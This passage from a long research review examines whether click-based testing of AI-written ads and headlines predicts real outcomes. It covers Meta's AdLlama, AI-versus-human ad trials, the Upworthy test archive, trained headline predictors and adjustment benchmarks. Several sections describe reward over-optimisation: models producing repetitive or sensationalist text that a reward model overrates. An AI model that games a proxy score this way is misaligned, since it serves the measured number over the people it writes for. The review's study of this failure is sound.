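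*Clicks Versus Conversion* (Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger, 2025) compared two ways of choosing which products to recommend in the online shops of the Swiss retailer Digitec Galaxus. Recommending the products that shoppers were most likely to order increased the value of sales over five times as much as recommending those they were most likely to click.

All three studies tested whether clicks help software find the right customers or products. A researcher comparing two messages instead needs to know whether the message that causes more clicks also causes more sales. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, come closer to answering this with 2,226 lift tests on Meta. They compared the extra conversions per dollar that each campaign caused with the number advertisers usually credit to it, which counts conversions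 within seven days of a click. The credited number explained only 19% of the variation in extra conversions per dollar between campaigns. It already excludes clicks that don't lead to a conversion, so a raw click count would probably do no better. But the campaigns also differed in product, audience and budget, and clicks might predict sales better when only the wording changes.

Donati and Song's study compared versions of a single post. Opposing comments raised clicks by 15% on Facebook, but in a separate survey experiment, similar comments reduced donations to Color of Change by 7.2%. The two experiments involved different people, and survey participants had to look at the post, while Facebook users could scroll past it. Even so, a charity that judged its posts by clicks alone would leave up comments that may reduce donations.

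## AI-made advertisements in live campaigns

Researchers have tested AI-made advertisements on ordinary users of Facebook, Google's advertising network, Instagram, WhatsApp and X. The main results are all click rates, but the comparison was sometimes with a professional designer's work, sometimes with that of a pair of paid amateurs, and in the Facebook test only with an earlier AI model's.

### Turning past clicks into a training signal

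Meta gives advertisers a tool called Text Generation. The advertiser types in a text, a language model suggests variations, and the advertiser can use, edit or ignore them. One advertisement can carry up to five versions of its text. The tool's early models learned by imitating example rewrites of existing advertisements. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta then trained a new model, AdLlama, to write text that people click on:

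1. Many advertisers had already written several texts for the same advertisement and let Meta test them. The researchers collected about 7 million pairs of these human-written texts. Both texts in a pair had the same image and targeting, and each had at least 2,000 impressions. The researchers marked the one with the higher click-through rate as better.
2. They trained a reward model, which reads a text and gives it a score, to score the better text in each pair higher.
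3. AdLlama wrote new texts and the reward model scored them. An algorithm then adjusted AdLlama to make high-scoring texts more likely, and the cycle repeated.

The scores translate into a prediction about any two texts, where *a* and *b* are the scores of texts A and B:

probability that A has the higher click rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a half-point lead gives 62%. Training adjusts the scores to make these probabilities fit the labels on the 7 million pairs as closely as possible.

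On pairs it had not seen before, the reward model picked the better text about 57% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. Random variation in clicks partly explains why its accuracy was not higher. A text with 2,000 impressions and a 3% click rate gets about 60 clicks, but chance often moves that number by eight or more, so some pairs must have the wrong text labeled as better. Meta's software may also have shown the two texts to different kinds of people (divergent delivery). If so, the reward model partly learned which texts reach people who click often.

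AdLlama's training also included two penalties:

objective = score − *β* × drift − *α* × length

Drift is how far AdLlama's writing has moved from that of the model it started as, and *β* and *α* are the weights of the two penalties. The researchers added the length penalty because the model tended to write too much. Even with both penalties, the text eventually became repetitive or irrelevant while its scores kept rising. This is called over-optimisation, and it probably happened because AdLlama had begun to produce text that the reward model mistakenly scored highly. The researchers therefore used a version from before the text got worse, which they chose with the help of another reward model and a small number of human ratings.

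### What the AdLlama test measured

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave AdLlama to 17,217 American advertisers and a model trained only by imitation to another 17,632. Jiang and colleagues found that click-through rates on Facebook's mobile feed were 6.7% higher for advertisers given AdLlama (p = 0.0296), at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%, or two extra clicks per thousand impressions.

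The size of the gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 13%. The raw click rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a relative gap of 13%. Adjusting for the advertisers' earlier click rates and other characteristics halved that gap.

The test shows that training on clicks worked better than training by imitation. It can't show whether AdLlama writes better advertisements than people do, because both groups had an AI tool. The result also dates from 2024, and AdLlama was built on a small version of Llama 2, a 2023 model far weaker than those in the petition and canvassing experiments.

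Advertisers, not the model, decided which texts to run. Those with AdLlama created 19.9 variations on average, compared with 16.8 in the other group, although they made about the same number of advertisements. Meta's software favours the versions that perform best, so having more versions to choose from could have raised clicks even if the individual texts were no better. The 6.7% is therefore the effect of giving an advertiser the tool, which may differ from the effect of an AI-written text on a reader. (All five researchers worked for Meta at the time.)

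### AI images against human designers

*The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), by Hyesoo Lee and colleagues at New York University (NYU) and Emory University, compares AI-made advertisements with human-made ones. The researchers ran advertisements for beauty products on the Google Display Network, which places banners on websites and apps. Human experts designed some of the images, an AI edited some of those designs, and an AI made other images from scratch. The fully AI-made advertisements got up to 19% more clicks than the human-made ones, while the AI-edited advertisements did not do significantly better than the human-made ones.

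*AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, a blog post by Dataïads, a company that sells AI advertising tools, gives click-through rates of 3.73% for the human advertisements and 4.44% for the fully AI-made ones. The test had 105,999 impressions and 4,026 clicks across ten conditions. If impressions were split equally among the conditions, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points, or 5% to 33% more clicks. Divergent delivery, in which the platform shows different advertisements to different kinds of people, could also account for some of the gap.

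The failure of the edited images is surprising, because people often use AI to polish existing work. According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, the researchers explain that an AI editing a picture has to work around the existing design, and consumers found the results less realistic. An AI that starts from nothing can choose the composition and colours together. An earlier version of the research, *The Impact of Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* by Lee, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), found the same pattern in existing data and laboratory experiments.

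Advertisements did best when the AI also redesigned the product's packaging. Dataïads puts this extra gain at about 15%. Combined with the 19% gain, that would make a total of about 37%, which conflicts with the "up to 19%" in the paper's abstract, so the 15% figure is doubtful. Clicks on these advertisements may also be less likely to lead to purchases, because a shopper who likes the bottle in the picture may leave after seeing that the real one looks different.

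An Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company produced a much larger gap. In *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura combined an image generator with two networks, one that predicts how well an image will perform and another that predicts whether it suits the brand. The system improves by active learning, using the results so far to decide which images to test next.

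The system's images had an average click-through rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's, according to *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher. The system's rate was therefore 51% higher. A rival AI that optimised only for attractiveness reached 0.78%. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that most of the system's lead came from how it selected images rather than simply from using AI to make them. The comparison involved only one designer, who seems to have worked without the feedback the system had.

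Eighteen months later, the company tested the system again without retraining it. Its images got a click-through rate of 3.38%, compared with 3.24% for the company's current human-made campaign. INFORMS presents this as proof that the system's learning lasted, but its lead had shrunk from 51% to 4%. The human campaign may have improved, or the system may have gone out of date. (Both rates were also several times higher than before. The test took place in a busy booking season, which may have mattered far more than who made the images.)

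### What a label costs

The NYU and Emory researchers also told some viewers that AI had made or edited the advertisement. According to the abstract, this disclosure reduced effectiveness "by up to 31.5%". NYU Stern's summary, *The AI Advertising Paradox*, gives the figure without "up to".

The Decoder explains that the 31.5% figure compares labelled AI advertisements with unlabelled human ones. Dataïads gives click rates of 2.56% for the labelled AI advertisements, which it describes as an estimate, and 3.73% for the human ones. But the effect of a label is the difference between an AI advertisement with the label and the same advertisement without it. If the labelled advertisements would otherwise have reached 4.44%, like the fully AI-made ones, the label cut clicks by 42%. If they would have done only as well as the human ones, it cut them by about 31%. The labelled group included both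 fully AI-made and AI-edited images, so the true figure may lie in between.

A large drop in performance from disclosure is plausible, since disclosure also removed the measurable benefit of the fundraising letters that Niu and colleagues tested. However, disclosure may affect clicks and sales differently. In Lee's *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, labelling AI-written summaries of customer reviews as AI-written increased early engagement but reduced purchases.

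MediaPost's *IAB AI Labeling Cuts Clickthroughs by a Third* reports that the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, has cited the 31.5% figure in the debate about regulation, arguing that advertisers should disclose AI only where its use could mislead people. The figure comes from one campaign for beauty products, which is weak evidence for an industry-wide rule. The loss of clicks probably also depends on where the label appears. Google is putting its AI disclosures in a panel that people reach through a menu on the advertisement. Few viewers are likely to open the panel, so these disclosures should reduce clicks much less than a label on the image would, but they will also inform far fewer people.

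### Advertisements that people made with AI

In other campaigns, people kept more control. Zaino, in *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?*, describes an experiment by Madhav Kumar and Anuj Kapoor with over 21,000 customers of an Indian retailer of eco-friendly products. Each customer received one of three advertisements on WhatsApp:

- a video in which an AI-generated presenter spoke a script adapted to the customer's past purchases
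- a personalised image with text, the usual format for marketing on WhatsApp
- a video that was the same for everyone.

The click-through rate for the personalised video was 9.4% higher than for the image and 6.5% higher than for the generic video. The retailer's marketing team controlled the message, and AI only produced the video. The experiment therefore measures the value of personalised video, which would be impractical to make for thousands of customers without AI. Sending each message directly to a chosen customer also avoids divergent delivery.

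Zaino doesn't give the underlying click rates, but if the three groups were the same size, a relative gain of 6.5% would be statistically significant only if about a fifth of the customers clicked. Kumar and Kapoor warn that the novelty of the technology may have attracted some of the clicks, because each customer saw only one advertisement.

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, found no gain in clicks from making advertisements with an AI agent instead of another person. They randomly assigned 2,234 online workers to either kind of partner to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent was based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants had 40 minutes and did not know which kind of partner they had. The researchers then ran 2,000 of the advertisements on X and analysed the results for 1,962. The test produced 4,932,373 impressions and 7,546 clicks.

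The advertisements by human–AI teams did about as well as those by human pairs. The 95% interval runs from about 6% fewer clicks to 4% more, which rules out a gain as large as the 19% in the Google campaign. Human raters scored the human–AI teams' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale, but their images 0.14 points lower. Advertisements with higher-rated text got more clicks, about 3.5% more per point, so a 0.32-point advantage would add only about 1%.

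The human pairs could also use an AI image generator, DALL-E 3, so the test compares two ways of working with AI rather than AI with unaided people. Unlike most studies, Ju and Aral's also measured what happened after the click. They gave each advertisement its own link to the report and recorded how long people spent reading. Reading time did not differ between the two kinds of team either.

### Why the results differ

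| Where it ran | Comparison | Outcome | Effect | Conversions measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | AdLlama and an earlier AI model | Clicks | +6.7% (3.1% to 3.3%) | None reported |
| Google Display Network | Fully AI-made images and human experts' images | Clicks | +19% (3.73% to 4.44%) | Only purchase intention, in a laboratory |
| Google Display Network | AI-edited images and human experts' images | Clicks | No significant difference | Only purchase intention, in a laboratory |
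| Google Display Network | Labelled AI images and unlabelled human images | Clicks | −31.5% (3.73% to 2.56%) | None reported |
| Instagram | AI system and one professional designer | Clicks | +51% (0.65% to 0.98%) | None reported |
| Same company, 18 months later | Same AI system and a newer human campaign | Clicks | +4% (3.24% to 3.38%) | None reported |
| WhatsApp | Personalised AI video and personalised image | Clicks | +9.4% | None reported |
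| WhatsApp | Personalised AI video and generic video | Clicks | +6.5% | None reported |
| X | Human–AI teams and human pairs | Clicks | No significant difference | No, but reading time showed no difference |
| Email | Best of 25 AI-refined messages and best of 7 human ones | Opens | +36.2% | None reported |
| Push notifications | Best of 10 AI-refined messages and best of 3 human ones | Opens | +46.7% | None reported |

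*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) reports the email and push results, which come from two campaigns with samples of over two million each. They are weaker evidence for AI than they look, because the AI had more than three times as many attempts as the human writers. If AI and human messages were equally good on average, and their open rates varied with a standard deviation of 20% of the mean, the best of ten messages would still beat the best of three by about 12%. The AI-refined messages clustered near the top of the rankings, though, so the number of attempts probably doesn't fully explain the results.

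Companies benefit from being able to produce more advertisements cheaply. In Ju and Aral's experiment, people with an AI partner each produced 50% more advertisements, although the advertisements got no more clicks on average. A company that tested all of them and kept the best might well have benefited from having more to choose from.

This helps explain the pattern in the table. The largest gains come from the Instagram system, which used performance data to select its images, and from comparing the best of many AI messages with the best of a few human ones. Ju and Aral deliberately ran advertisements from across the range of predicted quality and found no difference. The fully AI-made images on Google are an exception, since nothing suggests that the researchers selected them by their clicks. But that test was small, and the true effect could be much lower than 19%.

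The choice of opponent also matters, and beating an imitation model, one designer or a pair of online workers does not show how AI would do against a good agency. The marketing researcher Oded Netzer argues that individual A/B tests capture only snapshots of particular uses. The appearance of AI ads may also vary between campaigns, which matters because *AI Disguise* found in an advertising platform's records that AI images got more clicks only if they did not look AI-made.

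### Training on clicks and then counting clicks

AdLlama's designers trained it to get clicks and then judged it by clicks. This was a valid test of the training because the clicks came from Facebook users, not the reward model. If AdLlama had only learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, its texts would not have done better on Facebook. But the test can't show whether the extra clicks led to extra sales. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that click rates are a proxy for conversions, and say they used clicks because conversions are rarer and therefore noisier.

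Suppose a shop sells a coat for £90 and tests two advertising texts, each with 10,000 impressions. The text that states the price gets 300 clicks and 12 sales, while the one that omits it gets 330 clicks and 11 sales, because some people click only to find out the price. In training data labelled by clicks, the text without the price would count as better. A model trained on many such pairs would learn to leave prices out, and a test that counted clicks would show this as an improvement.

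There is no evidence that AdLlama attracts visitors who are less likely to buy, but a small drop in the share who buy would cancel its gain. If that share fell from 2% to 1.87%, the 6.7% increase in clicks would bring no extra purchases. The concern is realistic, since Wernerfelt and colleagues found that extra customers cost more when Meta's software targeted likely clickers instead of likely buyers. However, their study changed who saw the advertisements, not the wording. The same question applies to the Instagram system, because INFORMS reports only its click rates.

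Purchases are rare, which is a good reason not to train a model on them but a weaker reason to leave them out of the final test. Each group had more than 17,000 advertisers, and Meta could have added up the purchases in each, at least for the advertisers that report sales to it. Even an imprecise total would have given some indication of whether the extra visitors were buying.

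## Archives of past randomised tests

Meta trained AdLlama's reward model on the results of advertisers' past tests, but outsiders can't inspect those results. One publisher's old tests are now public, so anyone can use them, instead of running a new experiment, to study what makes people click.

An old test remains useful because people were randomly assigned when it ran. If software randomly chose which of two headlines each visitor saw in 2014, researchers can still compare the headlines fairly years later. Analysing the existing data also exposes nobody new to a misleading message.

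### The Upworthy Research Archive

Upworthy is an American publisher whose articles spread very widely on Facebook. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) presents the results of 32,487 tests that Upworthy ran between 24 January 2013 and 30 April 2015. Each test compared several "packages", usually four or five, for the same article. A package was a headline with an image and sometimes a line of text. The tests recorded 538 million impressions and 8.2 million clicks, an average click-through rate of 1.52%.

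When someone opened a page on Upworthy's site, the server picked a package at random and showed it as a link to another article. No software predicted which readers would like which version, so the tests avoided the divergent delivery that distorts A/B tests on Meta. In one test, a plain headline about New York's water supply got 15 clicks from 2,675 impressions (0.56%). Another headline for the same article, which credited Yoko Ono with holding back gas fracking, got 34 clicks from 2,734 impressions (1.24%).

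Some features of the tests limit their use in research. Packages sometimes appeared at the bottom of a page, where many visitors never saw them, although each visit still counted as an impression. This makes differences harder to detect but doesn't favour any version. Editors also watched the running totals and stopped a test when they were satisfied, which tends to exaggerate the winner's lead because they were more likely to stop when a version was ahead partly by luck.

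The audience also changed from one test to the next. Staff told Matias and colleagues that when an article about a celebrity spread widely, that celebrity's fans could temporarily make up most of the people in a test. Headlines can therefore be compared within a test, but one with a 2% click rate in one test isn't necessarily better than one with a 1% rate in another.

### The tests to leave out

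A more serious fault is that 7,004 of the archive's tests, or 22%, may not have been properly randomised, as Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) reported in *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive*. The likely cause was a cache, which stores finished pages so that the server doesn't have to build a new one for every visitor. The server still chose packages at random, but the cache probably gave everyone the same package for a while before switching to another. Readers who came at different times then saw different packages, and they may have differed in other ways too.

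The problem showed up as unequal numbers of impressions for packages in the same test. Matias and colleagues advise anyone studying cause and effect to drop every test from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014, which leaves about 25,500 tests. They have added a column to the data that marks the tests to drop.

### Early attempts to predict the winner

Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024), in *LOLA*, used the archive to find out whether language models could replace headline tests. They kept the 17,681 tests in which only the headline varied, with an average of 4.37 headlines each, and had models pick the one with the highest click rate. GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing, and GPT-4 was right 37.85% of the time. A version of Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) reached 46.86% after they had trained it on the results of other tests. (They removed the image tests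 but apparently not the tests from the faulty period, so some of the recorded winners may be unreliable.)

Ye and colleagues concluded that prediction could not replace live testing, and combined the two. Their method, LOLA, treats a prediction as a small amount of past data. A predicted click rate of 1%, for example, might count as 1,000 impressions with 10 clicks. The algorithm then shows readers whichever headline could still plausibly be the best, and real clicks gradually outweigh the prediction. In simulations with the archive's data, LOLA collected 8–9% more clicks than an ordinary A/B test when traffic was scarce, and 4–5% more when it was plentiful.

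### Asking a model and training it on clicks

In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, a November 2026 preprint, Jung and An compared two ways of using a small model, Qwen3-8B. The first was to ask it which headline it would click on. The second, which they call grounding, was to train it on the impressions and clicks from past tests.

They left out the faulty period, trained on tests created before 1 October 2014 and evaluated on later ones. Splitting by date matters because editors who disliked a result could adjust the headlines and test them again, and the archive lists the second attempt as a separate test. A random split could put the first attempt in the training data and its near-copy in the evaluation data. Splitting by date prevents most of this and also resembles real use, where a model scores headlines written after its training.

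From each later test, Jung and An took the two headlines whose click rates differed most clearly, provided the difference was statistically significant and both had the same image and opening paragraph. This gave them 2,892 pairs, and guessing would get half of them right.

| Predictor | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click on | 53.7% |
| Simple classifier trained on the words in past headlines | 69.4% |
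| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which headline got the higher click rate | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier trained on numerical summaries of past headlines | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on click counts | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on each headline's share of the clicks | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on click counts | 87.4% |

A model with 0.6 billion parameters that was trained on clicks beat Opus 5.5, one of the strongest commercial models, so this training mattered far more than size. Better prompting helped less than training. Opus reached 73.7% accuracy on a sample of 600 pairs with long reasoning and a vote across five answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 71.2% on the full set when each prompt included ten similar pairs with their winners.

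The archive is public, so the models might have memorised the results. Jung and An checked this for Qwen3-8B by giving it the first half of each of 600 headlines, and it completed only one exactly. They did not check Opus, but memorisation would have raised its score and so can't explain why it did worse.

The 86.5% needs careful interpretation because the pairs exclude close contests. The average package got about 54 clicks, so a typical significant difference would be roughly 44 clicks against 64. The trained model picked the best of all the headlines in a test 46.1% of the time, compared with 25.1% for guessing. Ye and colleagues' model had about the same accuracy in 2024, although the two evaluations used different sets of tests. No predictor could reach 100% on this task, because luck often decides which of several similar headlines finishes first.

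### Why question headlines mislead the asked model

One pair of headlines was about Batman's mental health. The one ending in "What gives?" had a click rate of 0.27%, and the other, a plain statement, had 1.20%. Both Opus and the untrained Qwen3-8B picked the question.

Across the 2,892 pairs, headlines with a question mark lost more often than they won against headlines without one. The correlation between having a question mark and winning was −0.174. The correlation for Qwen3-8B's picks was +0.075 before training on click shares, so it tended to pick the type of headline that readers clicked less. Opus's picks had a negative correlation, as readers' clicks did, but it was less than half as strong (−0.072). After training on click shares, Qwen3-8B's correlation was −0.176, almost the same as the readers'.

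The untrained model still favoured headlines with question marks when Jung and An asked which headline had got the higher click rate, instead of which it would click on. They interpret its answers as reflecting what people say they like rather than what they click. That is plausible, but they didn't survey any people, so the study doesn't show whether readers would also say they prefer those headlines.

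The result doesn't show that removing a question mark would increase clicks, because Upworthy randomised whole headlines. Its editors may have written question headlines for different reasons or put less information in them.

### Weak results for watch time

Jung and An also tried to predict how long people watch short videos, using KuaiRand, a public dataset from the Chinese app Kuaishou, which had inserted some videos into people's feeds at random. Each test pair was two of these videos, similar in length, that the same person had seen on the same day. The person had watched one of them to the end or for more than about 18 seconds, and the model had to predict which one.

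A Qwen3-8B model trained on viewing records was right on 56.2% of 3,000 pairs. On the 1,000 pairs that Jung and An also gave to Sonnet 5.5, the trained model scored 55.9% and Sonnet 53.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a list of what the person had recently watched raised Sonnet's score to 59.4% but barely helped the trained model.

The models read only the captions, which probably explains much of this. A headline is most of what a reader sees before deciding to click, while a caption contains little information about what keeps somebody watching. Training on behaviour had a clearer advantage for likes, but those figures came from non-randomised logs. Purchases and donations are more like watching than clicking, because they also depend on what people find after the headline.

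### Scoring new text without showing it to anyone

A trained predictor can score a headline that no reader has seen. A researcher studying AI persuasion could therefore have a model write deliberately manipulative headlines and estimate how many clicks they would get without exposing anyone to them. Jung and An suggest a milder use, in which editors test wording before publication.

Their count-trained model gives each headline a score, *s*, and predicts its click rate as:

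click rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *s*)))

Here *a* is the appeal of the article, which is the same for all its headlines. When click rates are around 1%, the ratio between two headlines' click rates is close to exp(*s*₁ − *s*₂), so a score that is 0.2 higher means about 22% more clicks. Because *a* cancels out, the scores can rank headlines for one article but can't be used to predict which of two articles will attract more readers.

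Asking a language model directly is a poor way to estimate the size of an effect. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, found that a model's raw answers recovered only 39% of the human effect in Upworthy tests. They closed the gap by using human data to learn the average human response that goes with each model answer, a step called calibration.

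Calibration assumes that the model's answer, together with what is known about the readers, captures everything about how the text affects them. It also assumes that the link between the model's answers and human behaviour stays the same for the new text. Researchers can partly check these assumptions on old tests, but Persson and colleagues conclude that they generally cannot verify an estimate for a new message without human responses.

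### Old readers and new writers

The archive's readers were mostly people who followed links on social media more than a decade ago. Headlines in Upworthy's style were new then, but other publishers copied them, and Facebook changed its software to show fewer of them. Jung and An offer mildly reassuring evidence about how well older tests predict responses to later headlines. Their predictors did three to four percentage points worse on headlines from 2015 when trained only on tests from before late June 2013. For the simpler of the two predictors they checked, more than half of that loss came from having fewer training examples. But this comparison spans only about two years, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a twelve-year gap.

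All the headlines also came from one publisher, though some patterns may hold more widely. ScienceBlog's *Simple headlines attract more online news readers* describes an analysis of more than 30,000 tests from Upworthy and the Washington Post, which found that people tend to click on simpler headlines. Despite this general tendency, a predictor trained on Upworthy's headlines might rank the Post's badly.

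Accuracy may be lower on AI-written text, because people wrote everything in the archive. When Jung and An removed one format at a time from the training data, such as questions or first-person headlines, accuracy on that format fell by about two or three points at most. But a headline from a modern AI model could differ from Upworthy's in many ways at once.

Schultzberg (2026) explains in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that a scorer's errors only change the apparent size of the difference between two versions if it is equally accurate on both, but can reverse the result if it is less accurate on one. A scorer that misjudges AI-written headlines more often than human-written ones could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about which perform better.

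### When the writer exploits the scorer

Choosing the highest-scoring text also favours texts that the scorer overrates. Suppose an AI writes 100 headlines whose true click rates vary with a standard deviation of 10% of the average, and the scorer's errors have the same standard deviation. The top-scoring headline's predicted advantage will be about 35% on average, but its true advantage will be only about 18%.

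Training the writer on the scores can do more damage by causing over-optimisation, as it did with AdLlama. Jung and An say their predictor could serve as a reward model for a writer, but they haven't tested it. In earlier work, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Clickbait?*, trained a headline writer to maximise a sensationalism score. This alone produced unnatural phrases, so they had to balance the score against imitation of ordinary headlines.

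Something similar can happen when the training uses real test results directly. In *From What Works to Why It Works*, researchers used 23,437 headlines from A/B tests. After standard training on the results, the word "shocking" appeared in 43.7% of the model's headlines, up from 0.7%, and the model's vocabulary narrowed. They reduced the problem by also giving the model hypotheses, each checked against the data, about why people engage with a headline, such as curiosity or a clear protagonist. Human evaluators preferred the resulting headlines 38% of the time and the standard ones 31.5%. These stated preferences don't establish which headlines would get more clicks.

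*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) describes another approach, in which one model pushes a headline towards engagement while another penalises clickbait. Such a penalty helps only with faults that someone has thought to measure.

Schultzberg proposes a stricter rule for deciding when a score is good enough to replace a live test. A company would use its past changes to estimate how often a change with a given score turned out to be harmful or useless. It would launch a new change only if that risk was low, abandon it only if the chance of a benefit was low, and otherwise run a live test. He tried the rule on 183 changes from the Upworthy archive. Scores and clicks were only weakly related, and all 183 required a live test under the rule.

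A scorer that passes can still go wrong later, and a company that stops testing the changes its scorer approves won't find out whether they work. Schultzberg proposes continuing to test a random share of those changes on real users. This is reasonable for ordinary headlines, but a researcher who scores manipulative text to avoid showing it to people can't audit the scores this way.

### What a record of clicks leaves out

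The archive does not measure whether people believed the headlines. About 98.5% of impressions did not lead to a click, but some of the visitors who didn't click must have read the headline and perhaps believed it. A false headline could mislead thousands of people and appear in the data only as a low click rate.

The Upworthy archive also contains no purchases or donations, and no information about individuals. Researchers can't follow a reader from one test to another, or find out whether a headline worked mainly on older people or on those who already agreed with it. The tests had no control group, so researchers also can't tell whether a better headline made people read more or drew them away from another article.

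Clicks also don't show whether a headline harmed its readers. A reader who felt cheated by the article and one who was glad to find it each count as one click. A predictor trained on these clicks will give a misleading headline the same score as an honest one that draws as many clicks, which is a serious weakness in a tool for judging whether AI-written text is manipulative.

### Other collections

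Few public datasets come from randomised A/B tests of messages. Of the four that Jung and An used, only Upworthy's did. KuaiRand randomised some of the videos people saw, but each video had its own caption, so the dataset can't isolate the effect of wording. The Washington Post gave one research team access to its headline tests. According to Harvard Magazine's *Simple Headlines Are Better* (2024), the newspaper ran two headlines for a story and kept the more successful one.

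There seems to be no public archive of fundraising tests on a similar scale. The large experiments on thank-you calls and donor letters each compared only a few messages, but training a predictor takes thousands of different wordings. A thousand tests, each comparing two versions of a letter with the 43,000 recipients per version calculated earlier, would require 86 million letters.

Matias and colleagues note that political campaigns were already running many online tests when Upworthy began. Some organisations may therefore hold useful records. To be as valuable as Upworthy's, a fundraising archive would need the full text of every appeal, including the losing ones, and the number of people randomly assigned to each. It would also need the amount each appeal raised and, preferably, later gifts from the same donors.

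## Observational records of advertising and giving

Few organisations publish randomised tests of their messages, but many keep records of what they sent and how people responded. These records are observational if nobody assigned the messages at random. Confounding is then possible, meaning that people who saw different messages also differed in some other way that affects whether they buy or give.

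The usual remedy is statistical adjustment, or comparing people who look alike in the data. Adjustment gives the right answer only if the data include everything that influenced both who saw the message and what they did next. Researchers can't confirm this from the data alone, because the data don't show what was left out. The best check is to apply the adjustment to data from a randomised experiment and see whether it reproduces the experiment's result.

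### Adjustment compared with 663 experiments

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, made this check with 663 experiments that advertisers started on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. The typical experiment lasted 30 days and covered about 7 million people. Many measured several outcomes, so there were 1,673 comparisons in all.

Because these were lift tests, the researchers had a trustworthy estimate of each advertisement's effect. They then tried to reproduce it without the control groups, as an advertiser who had none would have to, by comparing eligible people who had seen the advertisement with those who had not. In the typical campaign, 77% of eligible people had seen it.

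The researchers tried two kinds of adjustment. The first, propensity score matching, uses a model to estimate how likely each person was to see the advertisement. They sorted people into 100 bands by this probability and, within each band, compared those who saw the advertisement with those who didn't. The second, double machine learning, adds a model that predicts who will buy, and uses both models to correct the comparison. Each model makes predictions only for people whose data it was not trained on, so its predictions can't rely on memorised answers.

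The results are in terms of lift, measured among people who saw the advertisement:

lift = extra conversions the advertisement caused / conversions that would have happened anyway

| Outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Median lift from double machine learning | Median error, double machine learning | Median error, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper funnel, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 115 points | 128 points |
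| Middle funnel, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 103 points | 152 points |
| Lower funnel, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 57 points | 56 points |

The error is how far the estimate is above or below the experimental result. If 1,000 of the people who saw an advertisement would have bought the product anyway, a lift of 5% means 50 extra purchases, and an error of 57 percentage points means the estimate is off by 570 purchases.

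The estimates were usually too high, but scaling them all down would not fix them. In one group of comparisons, purchases typically rose by about 4% in the experiments, but the middle half of the double machine learning estimates ranged from a 62% fall to a 41% rise.

Adjustment with double machine learning still came closer to the truth than a raw comparison in about four fifths of cases. Both methods had smaller, though still large, errors for advertisements aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser.

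Moakler works for Meta, and the other two researchers became part-time employees to get access to the data. Their conclusion that advertisers need experiments suits a company that provides them. However, Meta doesn't charge extra for these experiments, and the findings imply that common methods exaggerate the effect of its advertising.

### Why rich data did not remove the confounding

The researchers had over 5,000 pieces of information about each person, including age, interests, past conversions and Facebook's own prediction of how likely the person was to respond. Few advertisers have comparable data. But nearly all of it described the person before or at the start of the campaign, whereas the software decided whether to show the advertisement through new auctions held throughout the campaign.

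Suppose Ana and Ben have identical records on Sunday, just before an advertising campaign for tents begins. On Wednesday Ana decides to go camping and starts reading reviews. Facebook's software detects her interest and shows her the advertisement. She buys a tent, as she would have done without the advertisement. Ben neither sees the advertisement nor buys a tent. Because the adjustment matches them on Sunday's data, it wrongly attributes Ana's purchase to the advertisement.

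Time online causes a similar problem. Someone who spends Wednesday evening on the internet has more chances both to see the advertisement and to shop.

The outcome of an auction depends partly on factors that are close to chance, such as which rivals are bidding or whether the advertiser has used up the day's budget. This helps because some people who want a tent don't see the advertisement. But the researchers could not separate the chance part from the rest, since Facebook does not usually store the data available to its software at each auction. Gordon and colleagues call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". They doubt that platforms will solve it, because Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day and storing the details would be very expensive.

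This benchmark compares people who saw an advertisement with people who didn't. Comparing people who saw different advertisements may be easier, because all of them were online and reached by the same campaign. The errors in the table therefore don't directly apply to studies that compare AI-made and human-made advertisements.

### Sibling advertisements on Taboola

Taboola places advertisements on news sites such as NBC News. In July 2023 it released GenAI Ad Maker, a free tool that creates images and captions for advertisers. Taboola's press release *New Study* (2026) describes research titled "AI Ads That Work", which covered more than 500 million impressions. The raw click-through rate was 0.76% for AI-made advertisements and 0.65% for human-made ones, a relative gap of about 17%.

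BestMediaInfo's *AI-generated ads deliver human-level CTR in live campaigns* identifies the paper behind the announcement as *AI in disguise*, by Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025). The version from January 2025 starts with 305,121 advertisements and 16.4 billion impressions. The rates of 0.76% and 0.65% come from a much smaller set of 4,633 advertisements, with about 370 million impressions, which the researchers selected in three steps:

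1. They kept only campaigns that included both AI-made and human-made images.
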